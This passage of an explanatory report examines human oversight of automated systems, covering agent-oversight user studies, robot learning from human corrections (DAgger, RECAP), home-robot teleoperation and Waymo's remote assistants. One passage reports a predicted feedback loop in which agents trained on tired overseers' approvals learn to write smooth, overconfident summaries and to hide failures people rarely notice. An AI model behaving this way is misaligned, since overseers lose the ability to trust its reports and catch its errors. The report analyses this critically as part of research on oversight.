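Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The images with wrong suggestions may have been harder, so automation bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, the design shows why how often people agree with a system can't establish that they are checking it. A reviewer who copied every suggestion would look excellent as long as the suggestions were good.

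The Austin incident was the reverse of automation bias, in that the machine had stopped but then acted on what the assistant told it. Training staff to be sceptical of the software solves only half of the problem if the software accepts whatever they tell it.

Repetition is another reason for poor checking. Programmers who approve an agent's commands one after another may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The experiment described earlier, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, is consistent with this. Doctors have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 clinicians responded to automatic warnings and reminders. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during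 a patient's visit. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose.

They found no effect of workload as such, and no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert over time. If the same is true of software agents, rest breaks alone won't make programmers read permission requests more carefully. Not repeating requests they have already answered would help more. The problem could be worse with agents than with medical reminders, because a doctor can ignore a reminder and get on with treating the patient, while a programmer usually has to click something before the agent continues, and "approve" is the quickest way to get the work moving.

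### Can people find an agent's mistakes?

The studies so far concern cars, X-rays and medical alerts. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested people with Magentic-UI, a software agent that uses a web browser on their behalf. It shows a trace (a record of its plan, actions and reasons) along with screenshots. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

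In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could edit its plan, take over the browser or ask it to try again. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

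People often saw the warning signs and went ahead. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway. Another read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket, when the basket contained two. Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and that it was hard to catch up after looking away. Here again, people lost situation awareness, and they did so within a few minutes.

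Some errors were a matter of opinion. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and participants disagreed about which to use. An overseer may therefore knowingly accept a flawed result, so a test would be unfair if it counted every such case as a failure of attention.

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants to judge an agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary described the result and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions.

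| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart seems to have misled people because its steps were sensible. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they would have done the task the same way. But an agent can visit the right website and follow the right plan, then read the wrong line of a table. Participants did better with the specification, though it took longer. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were.

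The third study was a fairer test. The researchers combined the specification with the original trace, linked each requirement to the evidence for it, and compared this new display with the old one. Each participant used both displays, and half of the answers with each display were wrong.

| Measure | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
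| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With 48 judgements per display, the difference in accuracy is two judgements. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants were also more confident with the new display when they accepted wrong answers, possibly because it showed a green tick next to each requirement that the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong.

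The study had so few participants that a larger one might find a real gain in accuracy, and the rise in confidence is uncertain too. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday life. If so, real users probably miss more errors than these participants did. However, a programmer who can run tests on an agent's code can check it better than someone reading a trace.

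### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people for an hour. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

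One argument is that as agents take on more work, users become less able to tell when an agent is wrong. Agents act in too many different situations for anyone to test every situation in advance, so somebody has to judge their actions while they work. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent prose. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept up the user's skill, and beginners may never acquire that skill.

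Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to Bainbridge's irony. Companies often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. In an invented example, tired overseers approve 95% of smooth, confident summaries but only 80% of summaries that list the agent's doubts. Training on these approvals would favour smooth summaries, even if the work behind them was worse, and smooth summaries would give overseers less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it, and an agent could even learn which failures people rarely notice.

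The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Evidence from the use of agents supports the claim that overseers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The missed errors at the aquarium also support this claim. But the claim that people get worse over time rests mostly on evidence from other technology. Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, the colonoscopy study involved an image detector that takes no actions, and a brain-activity study that Mitchell and colleagues cite had people write essays with a language model. For agents, they rely largely on users' own accounts of boredom and distance from the work. They describe no measurements of the same overseers before and after months of directing agents.

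The feedback loop is also a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and support it with findings that people prefer and trust overly agreeable chatbots. Those findings make the loop plausible, but to confirm it, a company would have to show that training on hurried approvals made an agent's reports more persuasive without improving its work.

Some object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. Another is that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Both points are reasonable, but neither proves that adaptation will fail. In Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, so they don't appear to have stopped paying attention.

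Another objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents will still fail, because they serve people whose needs differ and conflict. Their answer is strongest where the person supplies a preference or a permission, which an agent can't work out by becoming more accurate. For plain errors, it depends on how often the agent makes mistakes compared with its overseer. If the agent made them less often, a decline in the overseer's performance would matter less, and a person who kept overruling the agent might do harm.

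### When watching less works better

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined that last possibility in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, a doctor who is right 70% of the time might reach 85% with an AI that is right 90% of the time on its own. The difference between the team and the better of the two was −0.23 on Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues incorrectly summarise the result as teams doing worse than "either alone".

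When people were better than the AI alone, combining the two tended to beat either one, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance. People who were good at the task themselves were apparently also better at knowing when to rely on the AI. The experiments mostly involved single decisions, such as classifying an image, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works for an hour. They are still evidence against putting a person in the loop everywhere by default, and they support the rule from learning to defer, under which a system hands over the cases that the person handles better.

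Defenders of selective monitoring argue that overseers catch more harmful actions when they have fewer actions to review. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. An overseer who has to approve all 1,000 soon stops reading and catches two of the ten. If a filter instead sends the overseer 50 actions, including nine of the harmful ones, and the overseer now has time to catch 80% of those, they catch about seven. The benefit depends on how many harmful actions the filter passes on. If it passed on only two, the overseer would catch fewer than two on average, which is slightly worse than when reviewing everything.

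In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to either the usual reading by two radiologists or an AI-supported process. In the second group, AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings but found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group, and recalled women for further tests at a similar rate.

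In practice, the AI's benefits outweighed the risk that it would mislead radiologists, as false suggestions did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. It helped that somebody still looked at every scan, that the software did one narrow task that researchers had tested on many earlier images, and that the radiologists had kept up their own skills. By contrast, an automatic reviewer for a coding agent typically lets most actions through without a human check, and has to judge actions that nobody has seen before.

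Waymo's service is also a form of selective monitoring, since its assistants watch only cars that have requested help. In Austin, the selection worked. The taxi correctly stopped for the bus, flagged the right uncertainty and sent its question to a person while the answer still mattered. It isn't clear that constant watching by the same assistant would have helped. A better question might have helped, as might software that checked with another person when the answer contradicted what the car had detected.

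### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and they sort their proposals into six groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer writes down an answer before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent presents related changes together and seeks approval only where it needs human judgement |
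| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants known errors in the agent's output and counts how many the overseer catches |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
| Role design | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval |

There is some experimental evidence that friction reduces overreliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the designs less, and the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. A company that chooses its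 interface by customer satisfaction will therefore tend to remove the friction. Friction would also be tiresome if it applied to all 40 of an agent's actions in a session, so it suits a few serious decisions, such as deleting customer records.

Clearer displays have done less well. The combined display in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saved people a little time but didn't help them catch more errors. Participants valued its list of assumptions, which can make a mistake easy to correct, such as when the agent has wrongly assumed that a family lives outside Washington state. The list may be worth keeping even if the green ticks aren't. However, the researchers wrote the lists by hand, and an agent can't list assumptions it hasn't identified.

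Companies could measure how well overseers catch mistakes by planting errors in an agent's work, a measurement missing from most of this debate. If a company plants 100 mistakes and the overseers catch 60, it can estimate what share of real mistakes of the same kind they miss. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the overseers are getting worse, which would also test the main claim of Mitchell and colleagues. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to pass the tests instead of checking the work. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and a company can only plant the kinds of failure it has thought of.

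The colonoscopy result suggests that regular practice without AI might help doctors keep their skill, but the study didn't test this. It therefore doesn't show how much practice would be enough, or whether doing one examination in five unaided would suffice. Remote assistants might practice on simulated requests about rare scenes, since they may go months without a real question about a school bus. Waymo hasn't said whether its regular retraining covered a bus with strobing lights before January.

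## Does human help make a system need less help later?

If a self-driving car company trains its software on the answers its remote assistants give, the next car to meet the same problem may not need help. In recent experiments, robots have improved a great deal through this kind of training. It is less clear whether they need less help, because the main results are success rates and speeds, not how often a person stepped in.

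### Why copying a person isn't enough

The simplest way to learn from people is imitation. A person does the task, a program records what they saw and did, and the builders train a policy (a rule that picks an action for each situation) to copy them. But a good demonstrator rarely makes mistakes. An hour of careful driving contains thousands of examples of staying in the middle of the lane and perhaps none of getting back from the verge. If the trained policy lets the car drift slightly to the right, the car reaches a position that the examples don't cover. This distribution shift, caused by the policy's own actions, makes another mistake more likely, which takes the car even further from the examples.

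Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each step can cost at most 1, and the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrator visits. Then

extra cost compared with the demonstrator ≤ T² × ε

The limit on a policy's loss grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because a first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for one of 200 steps. This is the worst case, but on some problems a policy does lose about that much.

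### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects a person's answers in the situations that the learning system's own actions lead to.

1. An expert does the task while a program records each situation and the expert's action.
2. The program trains a policy to copy the expert.
3. The policy does the task, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reached.
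4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier records and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the builders keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

Early policies can be so poor that they mostly reach useless situations. The expert may therefore control some steps in early rounds, as long as the expert's average share of control tends to zero as the rounds continue.

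Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. With plain imitation, extra laps from the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, after five rounds of one lap each, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. In a *Super Mario Bros.* experiment, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that only copied the expert often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger's policies got stuck there too at first, but they learned how to get out from the expert's answers.

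DAgger's limit on the extra cost grows with T instead of T²:

extra cost ≤ u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations from all the rounds, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3 and ε is again 0.1%, the part that grows with the task's length is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200.

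The improvement depends on u staying small, so the expert must be able to recover from the policy's mistakes. An expert can steer a stray kart back to the middle of the track, but can't restore a glass that a robot has dropped. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u grows with T and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. Some policy of the chosen type must also be able to copy the expert well, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to u × T. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped training loss, which large neural networks don't have. The result is therefore a good reason to try the method on today's robots, but it doesn't guarantee that they will improve as the proof predicts.

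### Taking over only when needed

DAgger requires the expert to choose actions for many situations. The *Mario* experiment used 5,000 situations in each of 20 rounds, with a planning program as the expert. A person who handled one situation every two seconds would need about 56 hours. People also find it hard to say how far they would turn a wheel when the car isn't following their steering.

In a version called human-gated DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes control when something goes wrong, and the program learns from what they do. The person gives far fewer answers and can see the effect of each one. But they have to watch all the time, and if they step in late, their actions show the program how to recover from the problem but not how to avoid it.

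The robot can instead decide when to ask, as Zhao and colleagues' whiteboard-wiping arm did. The person then doesn't have to watch, but the robot gets no corrections for mistakes it doesn't notice. Training can also improve a system's questions, as it did for a small model on HiL-Bench.

### Sharing corrections across a fleet

A correction saves more time when many robots run the same policy. Suppose a mistake takes two minutes of help per robot per day, and three hours of corrections and training would remove it. The company would recover those three hours after 90 days if it had one robot, and on the first day if it had 100.

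In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque, Chen and colleagues study how a few supervisors should divide their time among many robots that learn from their help. They measure return on human effort, which is the fleet's performance relative to the amount of help it gets. In simulations with 100 robots, their best method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. They also ran a physical test with four robot arms and two remote supervisors.

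The number of tasks completed per hour of human help needs to be reported with the success rate. In a simplified example, one fleet completes 900 of 1,000 tasks with ten hours of help, and another completes 500 of 1,000 with one hour. The second fleet completes 500 tasks per hour of help, compared with 90 for the first, but it leaves half its tasks unfinished.

### What recent robots have learned

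Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combine corrections with trial and error. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and call their method RECAP. A robot attempts a task many times, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts a remote operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The training program uses these predictions to score the robot's actions:

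advantage = reward over the next few steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

In simplified form, each step has a reward of −1, and the value is minus the number of steps remaining. If the network predicts 100 remaining steps and, ten steps later, 85, the advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, because the robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten. If the second prediction were 95, the advantage would be −5. The program labels actions whose advantage is above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative, and trains the policy on both. In use, the robot runs with the label set to positive. The policy can therefore learn from failures and uncorrected attempts, which DAgger can't do.

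After this practice, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry as the same model had before, and failed about half as often. One made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, none with corrections | 50% more completed per hour |
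| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600, none with corrections | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Twice as many completed per hour |

The robots evidently improved at folding clothes without anyone taking over, although people still judged the results. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would fix everything. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, the quality of operators' corrections varies, and operators can't easily improve subtle qualities such as speed. Corrections are more useful for large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. Progress was also uneven, as the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round before it doubled.

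These results don't include a help rate, which may not have fallen by every measure. Suppose a robot attempts 12 tasks an hour and fails at 20% of them, so a person has to deal with 2.4 failures an hour. If its failure rate halves and its completed tasks per hour double, it attempts about 21 tasks an hour and fails at about 2.1 of them. Failures per completed task fall from 0.25 to 0.11, but the person still has almost as many failures to deal with each hour. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, recommends that evaluations report the rate of human intervention alongside success and speed.

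In newer work, robots keep learning while they are deployed. In *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from the robotics company AGIBOT ran one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots. The robots did tasks such as restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails, and people could step in. The program updated the policy as results arrived and sent the new version back to the robots. Average success over eight tasks reached 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. That is a high rate for tasks that can last three to five minutes, but it covers only the eight tasks the robots practised.

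*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that restocked crisps in a supermarket setting. Carefully selected training data raised its success rate from 0% to 32%, and one round of learning from experience then raised it to 42%. A second round made the robot less robust, probably because recordings of its own attempts had begun to outweigh the human demonstrations. Physical Intelligence guards against a similar drift by starting each round of training from the original model rather than the latest one.

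### Home robots that staff operate remotely

1X sells remote operation as a feature of NEO, its humanoid robot for the home, and also uses the remote sessions to collect training data. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X began taking orders in October 2025. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, NEO should normally work by itself, but the first owners will get one that can do only basic chores. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can book a session in "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset guides the robot through it.

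The employee can connect only after the owner gives permission, and rings on the robot's head change colour while the employee is in control. The employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras and, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, can also hear through the robot. Owners with a headset can operate the robot themselves.

Helping 1X's NEO robot resembles remote driving more than remote assistance, so each employee can help only one robot at a time. If 10,000 owners each booked an hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 people on eight-hour shifts. The company therefore has a strong reason to make the help temporary. It plans for NEO to learn from each session and need less help with similar chores later.

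TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that it uses data from real chores to improve NEO's abilities and safety, doesn't sell the data, and lets owners opt out. But 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes sharing data as a "social contract" for anyone who buys a NEO in 2026. PC Gamer's *I have no mouth and I must clean* quotes his reason: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

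1X promises to blur people in the video and to let owners put rooms off limits. As SMARTmania points out, blurring people doesn't hide letters on a table, and NEO can't clean a room it isn't allowed to enter. It can't collect data there either, so it may stay worst at cleaning the bedrooms and bathrooms that owners most want to keep private.

SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, during the robot's first public trials, and didn't see it complete any task by itself. Even with a person in control, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. A policy that only copies such slow demonstrations can't be expected to do better.

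Børnich has said that NEO will do most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well at first. In July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) described NEO's new touch-sensitive hands but reported that the robot still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. None of these accounts gives the share of chores or working hours that 1X's staff handle, so readers cannot check whether the sessions are reducing that share.

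Such a figure would also need to be measured on a fixed list of chores. An owner who asks NEO only to open doors may never need an expert. 1X has also ruled out some difficult work. It has blocked cooking for now and, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. These restrictions lower the help rate even if NEO has learned nothing.

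### The school buses in Austin

In Austin, extra human effort didn't quickly stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Waymo wrote on 5 November 2025 that it had updated its software, but the school district counted five violations in the next two weeks, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo finished installing it on 17 November.

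In early December, the Austin school district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh says his staff did everything Waymo asked, and that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total for the school year to 24.

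Waymo may not have used the new data before the later violations occurred. In January it said the session collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and that it was still reviewing the results. It also claimed a material improvement since its software update. The later violations show that collecting data doesn't by itself fix a problem, but they don't prove that the data was useless.

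The data may also have been the wrong kind. Recordings of lights can help software recognise a bus that is loading children. But in the recall Waymo reported to NHTSA, cars that had already stopped for a bus set off again too soon, which is a mistake in deciding what to do next. The violation on 12 January followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. DAgger suggests another problem, which is that two cars in a parking lot may not encounter the situations in which Waymo's cars went wrong, with traffic passing and children crossing the road.

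Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 that about 98% of drivers who received one violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. A fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, so it would be unfair to conclude from this that Waymo improves slowly, even though all its cars can learn from the same violation. A fair test would compare violations per bus encountered.

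The data may have helped eventually, as Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Outsiders can't easily check the trend. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents in the regulator's latest inquiry is confidential, and that the inquiry isn't a finding that the fix failed.

### Why the help rate may not fall

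Systems tend to learn common problems first because those problems supply the most examples. If a fleet of robots sends 100 requests for help a day, 80 about ten common problems and 20 about 1,000 rare ones, solving the ten common problems removes 80% of the requests. To remove 80% of the rest, the company would have to solve 800 rare problems, each of which comes up only once in 50 days. Collecting 20 examples of one rare problem would take 1,000 days. A fleet ten times larger would need 100 days, which is one reason companies want data from as many robots as possible.

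Companies also use improvements to move into harder places. Suppose a taxi service halves its help rate in its home city, from one request per 100 miles to one per 200. It then opens in a snowier city, where its cars need help every 40 miles. If 30% of the company's miles are driven there, the overall rate becomes 0.7/200 + 0.3/40 = 0.011 requests per mile, or about one every 91 miles. The fleet now needs help more often than before, even though the software has improved. To tell whether a system is learning, a company has to compare help rates in the same conditions over time.

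The corrections may be wrong. RECAP labels every action by a human operator as positive, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always make good corrections. If the operator makes a mistake, the robot learns to copy it. If a company trained its software on remote assistants' answers without checking them, its cars would learn from the wrong "No" in Austin to pass a bus that is loading children. Checking every answer takes more human time, but a company could start with those that contradict what the software had detected.

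A system also doesn't request help when it is confidently wrong. If a taxi mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it doesn't send a request, so no assistant's answer enters the training data. Training only on answered requests could therefore lower the help rate without correcting these mistakes. To find them, somebody has to review drives in which the software detected no problem.

Nor can training on earlier answers remove requests for permission, or for facts that only somebody at the scene knows.

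## What does reliance on people say about claims of autonomy?

Waymo describes its taxis as fully autonomous and keeps about 70 people on duty to advise them. This is consistent if "autonomous" means that software does all the driving within stated limits, as at SAE Level 4, because a vehicle can then qualify no matter how often it requests advice. If the word means operating without human help, none of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned has an autonomous vehicle, because all of them use remote staff.

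### What the companies withheld

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles had remote sessions, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. No company gave either figure. The companies, including Aurora in a letter from Interiano, responded to the question about frequency in different ways.

| Company | Reply about how often people help |
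|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies" |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, and the figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading" |
| Motional | No rate, but requests about unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% |
| Nuro | Publishing details could create security risks or reveal confidential information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question, and cited trade secrets for what it left unanswered |
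| Waymo | The raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding the software's performance, and the data are confidential |
| Zoox | No figure and no specific reason |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the companies are hiding their vehicles' "true level of autonomy", because cars that often need guidance still rely heavily on people. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, agrees. According to Futurism, she told *Wired* that if people knew how often assistants were involved, "it would be clear how far away truly autonomous vehicles are". She thinks this is why companies keep their remote operations quiet.

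She may be right about the motive, but a company with a low help rate might also keep it secret so that rivals can't tell how quickly it is improving. Waymo gives this reason, writing that the data would offer competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. That seems inconsistent with its claim that the number of requests isn't material. If a competitor could learn about Waymo's progress from the data, a regulator probably could too. Waymo cites the trend as evidence of progress in its letter, stating that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile.

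Waymo has a stronger argument about what a request means, since its cars resolve most of their requests before anyone replies. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests. The software resolves 800 before anyone replies, and human answers confirm the software's plan in 180 cases and change it in 20. A critic could accurately report that the cars made 1,000 requests for help, and the company could accurately report that people changed the cars' plans 20 times. Markey's second question would have separated the two figures, and if Waymo's account is accurate, the answer would have supported the company's argument.

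May Mobility is also right that the figures aren't comparable as they stand. One company may count every question, while another counts a session with five questions as one. Operating conditions may also differ, from shuttles on a few quiet streets to lorries on motorways. But if a company published its definition and conditions along with the rate, readers could at least follow its progress over time.

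The percentages in Motional's reply are hard to interpret without the total number of requests. Suppose its vehicles made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the share about obstacles then fell to 6%, the total could have dropped to fewer than 11, with other requests unchanged at ten, or stayed at 100, with other requests rising to 94.

### Can an adviser be doing part of the driving?

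Waymo's main reply to critics is that its staff advise the software, which stays in charge and can reject their advice. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, responds that being in charge of a task isn't the same as performing all of it. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo called an assistant's information "just one additional input". Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal has also been one input among many for decades, since a computer sets how much torque reaches the wheels, yet the person pressing the pedal is still driving.

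*All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes a Waymo taxi in San Francisco that entered a junction on a red light after a remote assistant told it the light was green. A moped rider lost control and fell, apparently in response to the taxi. The taxi didn't hit the rider, and no injuries were reported. Koopman asks what the assistant was doing, if not driving, since the person who decides to enter a junction on red is usually the driver.

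Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, dates the incident to January 2024 and develops the argument with an imaginary shuttle that follows a fixed track on a public road. Slightly condensed, the steps are these:

1. A driver on board uses an accelerator and a brake to obey the traffic lights.
2. The driver moves to a distant office with a video feed and the same pedals.
3. Buttons marked "stop" and "go" replace the pedals.
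4. Software starts and stops the shuttle, and the person watches for its mistakes.
5. When the software is unsure about a light, it also stops the shuttle and asks whether the light is red or green.
6. The person no longer watches, and connects only to answer that question. A machine-learning system receives the answer and moves the shuttle.
7. The company changes the person's job title to "remote assistant".

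Nothing technical changes at the last step, so the new title can't remove any responsibility the person had before. That part of the argument is hard to dispute, but the person's responsibility does shrink earlier in the sequence. At step 4 they must notice any danger the software misses, while at step 6 they only have to identify the colour of one light. If the shuttle then hits a pedestrian whom its sensors failed to detect, an assistant who gave the right colour isn't to blame. The example therefore shows that assistants are responsible for their answers but not for the whole drive.

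Koopman also assumes that the shuttle will almost certainly move when the person presses "go". Waymo's software checks advice before acting on it, so in some cases the car may not follow the advice, but the check did not prevent the school bus violation in Austin. Outsiders would need to know how often the software rejects advice, and how often it accepts wrong advice, to judge how much protection the check gives.

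Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may revert to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it requests help, then return to Level 4. The standard allows such changes during a trip. At Level 2, though, a person has to supervise the automation constantly and intervene without being prompted. An assistant answering one question on a screen isn't doing that, and the software continues to monitor for cyclists and pedestrians. Classifying the car as Level 2 therefore overstates the assistant's role, and classifying it as Level 4 leaves that role out.

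Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends remote assistance by comparing it to taxi drivers radioing their dispatchers about confusing situations and lorry drivers discussing bad weather with their fleet managers. Nobody concludes from these conversations that the drivers can't drive. A car that never requested help would either freeze or continue overconfidently. Miller's comparison works well for facts that nobody can see from the vehicle, but less well for the colour of a traffic light directly ahead, which a taxi driver is expected to identify without help. Miller does fault the industry for preferring not to draw attention to its remote staff.

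The companies base their position partly on guidance from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, that remote assistance can't perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman rejects the conclusion that assistants therefore have no role in safety. The auditors who examined Waymo's programme in 2025 checked it against the same guidance, so their approval shows that Waymo follows the industry's definition, not that the definition is a good one.

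### Six jobs instead of two

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman sets out six roles for people and calls the choice between "driver" and "assistant" the wrong question. People can fill each role on site or remotely.

| Role | What the person does | Example with a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the movement | Steers the car from an office |
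| Supervisor | Watches, and intervenes without waiting for a request | Presses an emergency stop |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan on request | States whether a light is red |
| Responder | Solves an open-ended problem | Works out how to free a stuck car |
| Standby | Stays ready to take on another role | Waits for the next request |
| Maintainer | Keeps the equipment fit for use | Charges, cleans and repairs the car |

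Waymo's assistants are mostly deciders and sometimes responders, which describes them better than either of the usual labels. A decider doesn't have to watch the road but must answer each question carefully. To test whether a decision mattered, Koopman considers whether a different answer would have changed what the system did. He argues that there was no point in asking if no answer could have changed anything.

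The test also fits cases where a car requests input even though it could confidently proceed. If the assistant agrees, the car does what it would have done anyway, but the request is made because an assistant who disagreed might stop it. Waymo can therefore be right that most answers change nothing, while Koopman is right that the people who give them play a part in safety.

Koopman cares about the labels because a company that treats assistants' mistakes as product defects could make it harder for crash victims to get compensation. In his account, American victims can sue a careless person for negligence, but if only a machine was at fault, they need a product liability case, which is more expensive and harder to win. He writes as an engineer and notes that he isn't a lawyer.

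### Why no single number settles it

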